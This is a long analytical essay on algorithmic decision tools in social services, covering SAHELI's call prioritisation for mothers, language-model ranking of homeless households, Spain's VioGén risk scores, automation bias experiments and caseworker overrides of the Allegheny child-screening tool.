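The agent counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It estimates her chance of being engaged the following week with and without a call, both if she is engaged now and if she isn't. Working out the best schedule for thousands of women is far too slow, so SAHELI uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle published in 1988. A woman's Whittle index is the smallest hypothetical bonus for leaving her alone that would make doing so as good as calling her, so a woman whom a call would help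 a great deal has a high index. Each week the agent recommends calling the women with the highest indices.

Suppose a health worker has time for one call and three women to choose from.

| Woman | Chance of listening without a call | Chance with a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If only the next week counts, the index is the same as the gain, and the worker should call A, which raises the expected number of listeners from 1.05 to 1.35. Calling C, who is the least likely to hear any advice, raises it only to 1.10. C ties with B, who hardly needs help, because the objective measures only how much a call changes, not how badly off the woman was to begin with.

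The full index also counts later weeks, which can help a woman in C's position. C moves ahead of B if she would keep listening for months once persuaded, while B would soon return to her usual habits anyway. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that 48% of the women in their study had less than a 0.2 chance of resuming on their own after stopping. In simulations that mixed such women with others who lapse and then return unaided, a program that counted only the next week could do worse than choosing at random.

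The agent has no listening history for women who have just joined, so the 2021 version sorted them into 40 clusters, using details such as age, education, income and who in the family owned the phone. It then predicted that each woman would respond like earlier women in her cluster. If women who share a husband's phone have responded poorly to calls, the agent may recommend few calls to other women like them. It can recommend only calls, not a different kind of help such as a home visit.

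ARMMAN does not collect caste or religion. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), a paper on a later version of the method, explains that the team instead tested for unfairness using education and income as markers of social and economic disadvantage. Caste and religion are sensitive, and not recording them has obvious advantages, but it also means that nobody can check directly whether women of one caste get fewer calls than others.

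### Did SAHELI's choices help?

Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three nearly equal groups and followed them for seven weeks from April 2021. In one group, staff called the women the agent recommended. In another, they called women in order of enrolment, which is close to what charities often do. The third group got no calls unless a woman asked for one. Staff made about 225 calls a week in each of the first two groups, without knowing which group a woman was in. By the end, they had called about a fifth of the women in each of those two groups.

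The researchers measured lost listening by adding up how far the number of engaged women fell below the starting number each week. The group without calls lost 1,944 woman-weeks. The agent's group lost 622 fewer, a 32% reduction (p = 0.044, so a difference this large would be fairly unlikely if the calls had no effect). The group called in order of enrolment lost 101 fewer than the group without calls, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.74).

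This is the section's best evidence for maximizing. Calling women in order of enrolment had no detectable effect on listening, though it seems fair because nobody jumps the queue. In the first week, 36% of those calls went to women who were already listening, while none of the agent's calls did. The direct comparison is less certain. The agent's group lost 28% less than the enrolment group, but the p-value was 0.098, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

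The gains came from being selective. In the first week, the agent chose women from only four clusters, whereas choosing by enrolment order covered 20. Mate and colleagues present this as good strategy, and it was for the objective they set, but women in the other clusters had no chance of a call that week.

A later trial tested decision-focused learning, a newer method that trains the agent's model directly on how much listening its choices would produce. The older method trains the model to predict listening as accurately as possible, then uses those predictions to choose whom to call. The trial divided 9,000 women into three equal groups, two of which each received 300 calls a week for six weeks. Verma and colleagues report that the newer method cut lost listening by 31% compared with no calls, while the older method cut it by 10%.

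Less accurate predictions are reasonable for choosing whom to call if they lead to better decisions, but the objective then shapes the predictions as well as the list. Training doesn't reward accuracy about a woman whom the model would never recommend, so a health worker shouldn't treat its estimate as a fact about her.

Listening is only a means to better health. The *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024) noted that nobody had yet shown a link between the agent's calls and what mothers did. A larger study has since looked for one by randomly assigning 34,453 women to an intervention or a control group. It compared women who got a recommended call with similar women in the control group whom the agent would have chosen. Interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in completed 1,554 interviews.

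Among women who got a call, 31% were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24% of the others (p = 0.04). For iron, the figures were 28% and 23% (p = 0.098). Verma and colleagues also report better answers about the baby's birth weight, but they counted a weight of 2.5 or more as correct, so a mother who accurately reported a lower weight was marked wrong. They highlight three questions from a survey that covered various health topics, which makes a chance result more likely.

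The calcium result is encouraging, but it shows only the effect of a call on women the agent selected. It doesn't show whether the agent selects better than a health worker would, or what happened to the women it passed over. ARMMAN began using SAHELI in April 2022, and Verma and colleagues report that more than 350,000 mothers have benefited.

### When a language model ranks need

SAHELI's developers at least wrote down an objective. An agency that asks a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to rank people by need may not know what rule the model is applying. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with homeless services in St. Louis, where official policy gives priority to the most vulnerable households.

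Researchers first gave eight models ten pairs of household profiles and asked which household in each pair should get long-term housing with support, leaving the other with emergency shelter. When the models saw only predictions of who would become homeless again, each one chose consistently, but GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always favoured the household at higher risk, while the others favoured the household likely to do better. A charity that switched models could therefore reverse its policy on which households it prioritises without anyone deciding to.

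The researchers then used two small models to rank 1,584 real households based on their answers to the questionnaires that local services use. They ran the models on their own computers to keep the answers confidential. Each model compared pairs of households, and a separate method combined the results into a ranking. When the researchers ran the same model twice on the same households, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean identical order. In one model's two rankings, sleeping in a car moved a single adult slightly up in one and slightly down in the other. Unanswered questions also affected the order.

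The models' rankings had almost no relation to the official vulnerability scores. This is limited evidence against the models, because critics say the official questionnaire is biased and too simple, and its scores barely predicted which families and young people got intensive housing help. But the questionnaire's flaws can't explain differences between a model's own runs, which would make a family's place in the queue depend on which run the agency happened to use.

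Run-to-run agreement can improve a great deal. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same households, tested three small models with instructions designed for consistency. Two runs now disagreed about the order of only 4% to 7% of pairs. The models still made circular judgements, putting household X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, in roughly 2% to 5% of all sets of three, compared with 25% for random guessing. For families, the model with the most stable ranking also had the most circular judgements, so an agency that checked only whether the list stayed the same would have missed the problem.

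Pokharel and colleagues regard this as unfair even if no racial or other group does worse overall, because a person's rank then depends on how the software happens to resolve its contradictions. They also warn that their tests can't detect a model whose bias is perfectly consistent. The ranking models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger models. But a real agency could also end up using small local models to protect confidentiality.

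Someone would still have to define "vulnerable" for a more capable model. In the follow-up's instructions, the more vulnerable household was the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even if it got help now. SAHELI has almost the opposite objective, which is to prioritise people whose prospects a call would change most. One sentence in a prompt can affect who gets help as much as the value of α does, and a worker can miss it just as easily.

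### Is it wrong to maximize?

The strongest defence of maximizing is that people also leave others out, and it is harder to see when they do. The Boston housing staff, for example, quietly favoured their traditional clients. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work in which caseworkers with discretion sometimes favoured less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from intensive help, so some workers were maximizing too. Policy often tells caseworkers to put the most vulnerable first, but their managers judge them on results.

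An explicit objective can at least be inspected. Tsang and colleagues could run the maximizing method 30 times on each network and count which groups it missed, but nobody can test a shelter manager's intuition that way. Scarcity strengthens the case for maximizing, because giving a place to someone it helps less leaves someone else without help. In the worked example, treating the small group fairly leaves four people in the large group without help, and they may also be homeless and at risk of HIV.

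This is a good argument against the view that software introduced exclusion into a fair system, but a weaker argument for maximizing, because an agent that guarantees each group a minimum share is just as easy to inspect.

The worker may also have to explain the decision to the person passed over. If one of the five isolated young people asks why somebody else got the training place, the honest answer is that they don't know enough people. That is painful to hear for someone who is already alone, and it has nothing to do with what they need. If places were given out by queue, the worker could say that others came first, or if they went to the worst off, that others needed the place more. A person might accept either reason and still be disappointed.

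Reaching more people is a good enough reason for a worker to have an uncomfortable conversation. The young person's complaint is harder to dismiss, because the agent passed them over for the same isolation that makes them need help.

The complaint is less likely to come up at ARMMAN, because health workers telephone the women on the list and the others don't know they could have been called. This makes the work easier for staff but doesn't help a woman like C. The charity limits how often it calls the same woman, so others do move up the list, but C may still wait indefinitely behind women who would respond better. ARMMAN could set aside a few calls each week for women in her position and measure how much this reduces listening overall.

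## How often do field teams follow the recommendation, and why?

A recommendation affects people only if the field team acts on it. The most quoted figure on how often teams do so comes from Spain, where police officers kept VioGén's risk score in about 95% of cases. That figure is troubling, as are the deaths of women with low scores. But further information is needed to establish that officers trusted the scores blindly, as critics often infer from the figure, or that their trust was misplaced, as critics infer from the deaths.

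### How VioGén grades a case

VioGén has run since 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own police forces. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form about the assault, the aggressor and her circumstances. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a version with 39 items, including whether the man has used a weapon, whether he is jealous or unemployed, and whether the woman is pregnant or depends on him for money. A formula turns the answers into a score for the risk of another attack, giving more weight to items that research has linked more closely to repeat violence. Since 2019, a second formula has estimated the risk of a lethal attack and can automatically raise the risk grade. The official in charge declined to disclose either formula.

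The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) sets out the current rules. The officer, never the victim, must complete the form, and should check the victim's account against other sources, such as witnesses and relatives. The victim should not leave the police station until the officer has finished the assessment, although the officer can revise it for up to 72 hours. VioGén then assigns one of four grades, each of which requires the police to take certain measures.

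| Grade | Some of the measures police must take |
|---|---|
| Low | Advise the woman on her safety, including online; ask the man to hand over any licensed weapons |
| Medium | Interview the woman in person; make occasional, random checks at her home and workplace |
| High | Check the man's movements often and at random; ask prosecutors to seek an electronic tracking device |
| Extreme | Guard the woman permanently; monitor the man intensively |

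Each higher grade adds measures to those of the grade below. Police must also reassess an extreme case within 72 hours, a high one within seven days and a medium one within 30 days.

The automatic grade stands unless an officer raises it, and officers cannot lower it. The rules allow them to raise it when they see signs of danger that the form's indicators do not reflect. So an officer who thinks the formula gives too little weight to a death threat already on the form has no clear ground for an override.

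### The case of Lobna Hemid

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid, a 32-year-old mother of four who lived near Madrid, told police that her husband regularly punched and kicked her and had just beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, an officer answered the 35 questions in the VioGén program, which rated the risk low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband left custody the next day. Hemid obtained a restraining order a few days later, but her family and friends say he largely ignored it. He killed her seven weeks after she went to the police.

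A police report noted that Hemid was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Her neighbours and staff at her children's school said the police had not interviewed them. The police have not released the completed assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether the main fault lay in the answers, the formula or the decision to leave the grade unchanged. When her brother-in-law later asked her public lawyer for help, he heard that the police would do nothing because her score was low.

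### The new version

Spain replaced the software with VioGén-2 in October 2024 and introduced a new protocol in the middle of 2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). The protocol abolished the lowest of the five old grades, "not appreciated", which English-language reports usually call "negligible". The Ministerio del Interior explained that the label did not fit later events in some of those cases, including serious assaults. Officers must now also tell a woman her grade and the most important indicators behind it.

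The share of active cases rated at the bottom of the risk scale has changed little. In 2024, 83% were rated negligible or low. In October 2025, 85% were rated low, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). A year later the share was 84%, according to Elia's *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (2026). Of the 106,992 active cases on 31 October 2026, 89,541 were rated low, 16,405 medium, 1,026 high and 20 extreme.

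VioGén also flags cases with indicators of very serious or lethal violence, and recommends that judges and prosecutors arrange a further expert assessment. But Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reports that the units that assess victims are overloaded or do not exist yet, although the prosecutor who leads work on violence against women considers VioGén-2 a good tool.

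Partners or former partners killed 48 women in Spain in 2025, according to the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Diciembre 2025* (2025). The total for 2026 had reached 47 by 23 November. Elia reports that 13 of the 47 women had an earlier complaint on record and that eight had restraining orders in force when they died.

### Were the scores wrong?

The best-known evidence against VioGén's accuracy comes from judicial reports covering most years from 2010 to 2022. The New York Times found the risk scores of 98 women who were later killed. Of those scores, 55 (56%) were negligible or low, which looks like a terrible record for a program meant to find women in danger.

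But most women in the system have a low rating. If 83% of women were in the bottom grades and the score were unrelated to the risk of death, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have come from those grades. The actual number was 55. The table applies these proportions to 100,000 women, using the government's figure that about 0.03% of women in the system have been killed.

| Per 100,000 women | Negligible or low | Medium or above |
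|---|---|---|
| Women with this rating | 83,000 | 17,000 |
| Killings if the score meant nothing | 25 | 5 |
| Killings in the proportions of the 98 cases | 17 | 13 |

On these figures, a woman rated medium or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman rated lower. The real difference in danger may have been greater, because the police gave the higher-rated women more protection, which probably saved some of them.

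This calculation could easily overstate how well VioGén predicts risk. The 83% covers cases open in 2024, including women whose ratings fell as months passed without another attack. The 98 scores are older, and some may date from a woman's first visit to the police, when ratings tend to be higher. If only 56% of women had a negligible or low rating at the comparable stage, we would expect about 55 of the 98 deaths to be in that group even if the score had no predictive value.

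The ministry could settle this by publishing how many women received each grade each year, and how many in each grade were later attacked again or killed. It has declined to give the scores of all 247 women killed between 2007 and 2024 after an assessment. It argues that homicide victims' scores are a poor test because some killings came more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner. Both points are fair, but researchers could account for them if they had the full data.

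The same caution applies to more recent deaths. The Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government, has asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires because three of the last four women killed in the region since October 2025 had a low rating. A review may well be worthwhile, but 84% of active cases are rated low, so three out of four is about what we would expect whether or not the score works.

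Killings are also so rare that even an excellent program would struggle to predict them. If a program put 17,000 of the 100,000 women in the higher grades, including 27 of the 30 who would be killed, those grades would still contain about 630 women for every one killed.

VioGén's designers therefore prefer to judge it on repeat attacks, which are much more common. According to the ministry, about 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% of those with a low rating have reported further harm. These figures also need to be compared with the rate in the higher grades. The government puts repeat attacks at about 15% of all cases. If that covers the same women, and 83% of them were in the bottom two grades, the rate among women in the higher grades must have been between 20% and 49%. So the score probably separates women by risk, at least roughly.

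A 2017 study by VioGén's own team measured the scores' accuracy more directly. When a woman who was attacked again was compared with one who was not, VioGén had given the first woman the higher score between about 66% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores are useful for deciding whom to visit first, but they put many pairs in the wrong order. A "low" rating carries a one in seven chance of further reported harm, so it is a poor reason to tell a family that the police won't do anything.

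Some risk ratings are wrong because the information entered is incomplete. Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain, told The New York Times that she repeatedly received low ratings because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell everything to the officers, some of whom she knew personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and the police protected her around the clock.

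### Did repeat attacks fall because of VioGén?

The ministry's main defence is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, says there would be more killings and violence without it. It does seem to have helped in some cases. A judicial official told AlgorithmWatch about a man in Seville who had to wear a tracking wristband because of his high score. Police saw the signal moving quickly towards the victim's home, broke in, and stopped him from suffocating her with a pillow.

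Police also need some way to choose whom to protect. A commander in Seville reported about 20 new cases a day, far more than his staff could protect individually. Before VioGén, the choice depended on the experience of whoever was on duty, and a young officer working late at night might have had very little.

The fall in repeat attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from comparing two periods and much else may have changed between them. If more women with less serious cases came forward, for example, the share who suffered another attack would fall even if police protection was no better. Protection could also have reduced repeat attacks without the score. The ministry could test future changes more convincingly by introducing them in some provinces before others.

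In *Policía predictiva*, Martinez, Garcia and colleagues accept that the few available data suggest a reduction in repeat violence, but point out that researchers outside the ministry can't get enough data to look for problems. The criminologist Juan José Medina Ariza considers VioGén among the best tools of its kind, but he told The Markup for *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* that nobody really knows whether giving police such tools improves their response.

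### What a 95% acceptance rate can hide

AlgorithmWatch traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, and Spanish officials gave The New York Times the same rate ten years later. The Markup also found it in a report by Eticas, a campaigning foundation that had only limited data. The figure is weak evidence of how officers use VioGén-2.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) treats VioGén as an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because officers mostly trusted its score despite warning signs. That may be right, but the acceptance rate can't show it. Suppose officers assess 1,000 women and raise the score for 50 of them, so they accept 95% of the scores. If those 50 were the only scores that were too low, the officers corrected every one. If 100 scores were too low and the officers picked their 50 cases at random, they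 probably corrected about five and missed 95.

Spain's rules also raise the recorded rate of agreement, because an officer who thinks a grade is too high has to keep it and is counted as agreeing. Officers may also express some disagreement through their answers on the form. An officer who is worried about a woman can answer "yes" to a question about jealousy when the answer is unclear, which may raise the grade without an override.

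The Basque police use a different questionnaire, and their officers, too, can raise the resulting risk rating but not lower it. A chief inspector told AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* that officers normally do raise it, which would make them far more sceptical than their Spanish colleagues, but the force does not record how often this happens, so the claim is hard to check. Officers would have good reason to raise the rating, since a preliminary study in 2022 found that the questionnaire gave a low rating to 53% of the cases on record as high risk.

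*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving a machine led someone into a mistake requires knowing the correct decision, and for many tasks people disagree about what that is. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

An experiment could still reveal a good deal about VioGén. Researchers could give officers past case files, change some of the scores at random, and see whether the officers' own judgements changed too. In live cases, officers could write down a grade before they saw the automatic one, which is what Ujué Agudo, a Spanish psychologist who studies these systems, recommends. If officers often dropped a higher grade after seeing a low score, and the women concerned then suffered more attacks than others with the same score, that would be strong evidence that they were deferring too much. (Whether overrides improve decisions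 is a separate matter, because officers can also be wrong when they disagree.)

### Doubting one's own judgement

Automation bias can affect even people who assess a case carefully. Agudo ran an experiment with a program like RisCanvi, which Catalonia uses to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. People agreed with the program when it was right. When it was wrong, they didn't follow it blindly, but it made them doubt themselves and change their judgement. Her account to AlgorithmWatch includes no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. It suggests that an officer could read a file carefully, suspect serious danger, and still dismiss that suspicion because of a low score.

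Other experiments that AlgorithmWatch describes found that people made similar predictions with and without a program's advice. In the minority of cases where the advice changed a participant's mind, the program had usually predicted that the person being assessed would not reoffend. If police officers respond the same way, a falsely reassuring score is more likely to sway them than a falsely alarming one.

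### When people resist the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, and its results seem at first to contradict the Spanish figure. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had done a five-minute arithmetic task and a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these people. Their pay depended on how one of their choices had performed.

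About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" program that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

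The warning made no detectable difference to how closely people followed the advice. According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), overseers are just as likely to follow a program whether or not it is fair. An earlier EU Policy Lab summary (2024) reports that the professionals largely ignored the advice. Even when a program gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the program.

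Gaudeul and colleagues report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias, but the biased advice still affected decisions. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair program, while the generic program led to discrimination against women and Italians. People can thus reject a great deal of advice and still make more biased decisions because of it, so a low acceptance rate does not prove good oversight.

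Gaudeul and colleagues also found that professionals followed the generic program more often when its preferences matched their own. They cite earlier research with the same pattern, including a study of street-level bureaucrats, the kind of public employees Lipsky described. A worker and a program can therefore agree because they share a prejudice, in which case neither corrects the other.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to the police. The professionals chose between strangers for a few euros, and nobody's safety was at stake. They also had to make an active choice every time, whereas a Spanish officer can accept VioGén's grade by leaving it unchanged. That difference could explain part of the gap between 55% and 95%, even if police officers are no more trusting than the professionals.

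### Too little time

Accepting the software's score also saves time. A Spanish police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Checking a low score might mean visiting neighbours or telephoning a school, and raising it to medium commits the police to an interview, random checks and another assessment within a month. An officer with a full caseload therefore has a strong reason to accept the score, even if they don't have much faith in the formula.

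Courts face similar pressure. Julián García, who was an examining judge in the Basque Country for 14 years, said magistrates sometimes have to decide on a protection order within an hour. He did not always defer to the risk score. In one case, a man watched his partner's home from a bench and rang her bell at night, but the questionnaire rated the risk low, apparently because it gave most weight to weapons and physical injuries. García judged the risk high and granted the order.

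These accounts make time pressure a very plausible cause, but they can't show how much more often it leads officers to follow the recommendation. The Joint Research Centre did not vary how long its participants had to decide. A useful test would give officers the same files and either ten minutes or an hour to decide, and would include some scores that were plainly too low.

### Fear of blame

Workers may also accept a score because it is easier to defend than their own opinion. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, said the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the victim's situation. Agudo thinks accepting the score protects workers less than it seems to, because people credit the system when things go well and blame the human for poor monitoring when they don't.

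This explanation is weaker for VioGén because officers can only raise the grade, and an officer who raises it is unlikely to be blamed for a death that extra protection might have prevented. Fear of that kind of blame should therefore increase overrides. If fear does keep the rate at 5%, officers are probably more worried about justifying the use of scarce patrols to their superiors.

Agudo's experiment suggests that the direction depends on which mistake people expect to be blamed for. Participants choosing between low, medium and high risk tended to choose medium, which she attributes partly to fear of being responsible for "convicting" someone. The 13 professionals interviewed as a follow-up in the Joint Research Centre study saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express any willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override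 a program. Without such guidance, workers take a personal risk whenever they override the program, but they rarely have to explain why they followed it.

### Persuasive explanations

VioGén gives officers a grade and a list of indicators. A language model can give a worker several paragraphs of reasons, which might help the worker spot a mistake or might make the recommendation more convincing. The Joint Research Centre's programs explained their advice with plus and minus signs beside each applicant's age, education and other characteristics, and people mostly made their own decisions. This is some evidence that explanations don't always make people follow advice, although a row of symbols is much less persuasive than fluent prose.

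The risk is greatest when the reader cannot compare the explanation with the person it describes, as with the clinicians who supervise ScopeAI's outreach workers. A language model can write a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis by using only the patient's answers that support it. An experiment could separate the effect of the writing from that of the advice by giving clinicians the same wrong recommendation alone, with a short list of the patient's answers, or with a polished explanation. If more clinicians accepted the recommendation when it came with the polished explanation, the writing would be weakening their oversight.

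## Do workers improve matters when they override the agent?

An override can correct the agent's mistake or introduce the worker's own. A yes-or-no recommendation, such as whether to investigate a family, has four possible results.

| | Worker follows | Worker overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | Right decision | Worker adds an error |
| Agent wrong | Agent's error goes through | Worker corrects an error |

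An acceptance rate like VioGén's 95% shows how often workers follow the agent's recommendations, but not how often those recommendations are right. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and a worker overrides 20.

| Where the 20 overrides fall | Errors corrected | Errors added | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Half where the agent is wrong | 10 | 10 | 80 |
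| Mostly where the agent is wrong | 15 | 5 | 90 |

Overriding the agent at random does harm because most of its recommendations are right. A worker improves on the agent only if the agent was wrong in more than half of the cases the worker overrides. If the worker overrides d recommendations and the agent was wrong in a share q of them, the number of right decisions changes by d × (2q − 1).

That formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If leaving a child in danger is four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, workers who investigate against the agent's advice do more good than harm when the agent was wrong in over a fifth of those cases. Workers who drop cases that the agent flagged have to be right more than four-fifths of the time to do the same.

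### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Much of the evidence on real overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help screen reports that a child may be at risk. State law requires an investigation of every report alleging abuse as legally defined. Screeners have discretion only over the rest, which mostly allege neglect and made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

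The first version used county records to predict the chance that somebody would report a child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The program turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could cancel it. Screeners could look up the underlying records, but the program did not explain its score.

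Allegheny County still uses the tool, which its Department of Human Services describes on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page as a support for professional judgement and not a replacement. But the county changed the model in November 2018 and again in 2019, so studies of the first two years cover a version that screeners no longer use.

### Scores that were wrong by accident

For more than a year, a fault made the program read some items in a family's records as zero, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. Researchers could hardly have shown screeners false scores on purpose, but the fault let them study how screeners responded to such scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

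Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low, but about 30% of the others. The investigations tended to support these decisions. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Staff were less good at rejecting false alarms. They overrode 34% of all the program's flags for mandatory investigation, and 43% of the flags that were wrong. They were therefore somewhat more likely to override a flag when it was wrong, but most false alarms still led to a visit.

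"Wrong" here means different from the score the model would have given with the right data, and that corrected score could also be wrong about the child. The results could have occurred without anybody noticing a mistake. A screener who paid little attention to the score and read the county's records would also tend to agree with the corrected score, because it draws on the same records. Screeners didn't ignore the tool altogether, since they investigated 58% of the cases that merited a mandatory flag before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. Still, screeners' own access to the records probably protected families more than any skill at spotting bad scores.

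These screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior colleagues who had worked without scores. New staff may use the tool better, but they could also be more exposed to the next fault.

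### The gap between Black and white children

Even a program that works as designed may treat groups differently. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points under the rule and 9 points under the screeners' decisions.

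The county then sent better data to Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, who published new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
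| Tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding still held, but the imaginary rule was stricter than the workers. It would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who decides. However, when Cheng and colleagues tried other cut-offs on the original data, the workers' gap was smaller each time. The first row of the table also shows that the workers' gap was almost the same before the tool arrived, so they may have narrowed the tool's disparity largely by continuing to decide much as they had before.

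A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. If a larger share of the Black children in these reports were in danger, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected. But if the county's records exaggerate the danger, the tool's larger gap would mean needless intrusion. The researchers tried to measure accuracy by checking whether children later entered foster care or were the subject of another report. In the original data, the tool alone was 51.0% accurate and workers with the tool were 46.5% accurate. In the new data, the tool was 48.4% accurate and the workers 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. An investigation can itself lead to foster care or prevent another report, so the decision affects the outcome used to test it.

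Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, call the comparison with a hypothetical rule "purely theoretical" because the tool wasn't designed to run alone. They compare workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap narrowed by about 3 points afterwards, including among reports with similar scores.

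Both findings can be true. Workers with the tool may treat Black and white families more equally than the tool would alone, and more equally than workers did without it. The imaginary rule is still worth studying, because an organisation short of money might remove the screeners. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that, before the tool, screeners were 9 to 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. But they found that the improvement was concentrated among high-risk reports, which the program sends for investigation unless a supervisor objects, so some of it may have come from restricting workers' discretion.

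In before-and-after studies, the effects of other changes can look like effects of the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), a summary of work by Stanford researchers, reports that the chance of an investigated family having a case opened for services fell by 20%. But it also fell by 18% for abuse reports that the county must always investigate, where the tool played no part. Repeat reports are better evidence for the tool, since they fell where screeners used it and rose where investigation was mandatory. Even so, the evaluation attributes this result to the tool and the accompanying policy changes together, and the later period overlapped with the pandemic.

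### A trial that measured harm to children

Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Better Together?* by running a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers decided whether to investigate reports on 4,681 children. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score relied mainly on the family's history and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Staff were free to disregard the score.

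The researchers then checked hospital records across the state. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Both results are close to the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers chose the index's six components in advance but not how to combine them. They detected no change in repeat reports or removals to foster care. The trial is still unusually good evidence because it randomised access to the tool and measured injuries rather than agreement with a score.

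The teams achieved this by changing which children they left alone, not by obeying the tool. They investigated no more children overall, and no more of those with high scores. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had no score, but only about 0.1 above when they did (p = 0.070 for the difference). With the score, the teams seem to have become better at recognising which high-risk families did not need a visit.

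Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They grouped the children who had no score on display by whether the workers investigated and whether the tool would have. They had to make assumptions about cases where the workers and the tool disagreed, because nobody can observe the result of the decision not taken. They assumed, in the tool's favour, that children whom only the workers investigated would have done just as well without a visit. For children whom only the tool would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone, though the difference was within the margin of error.

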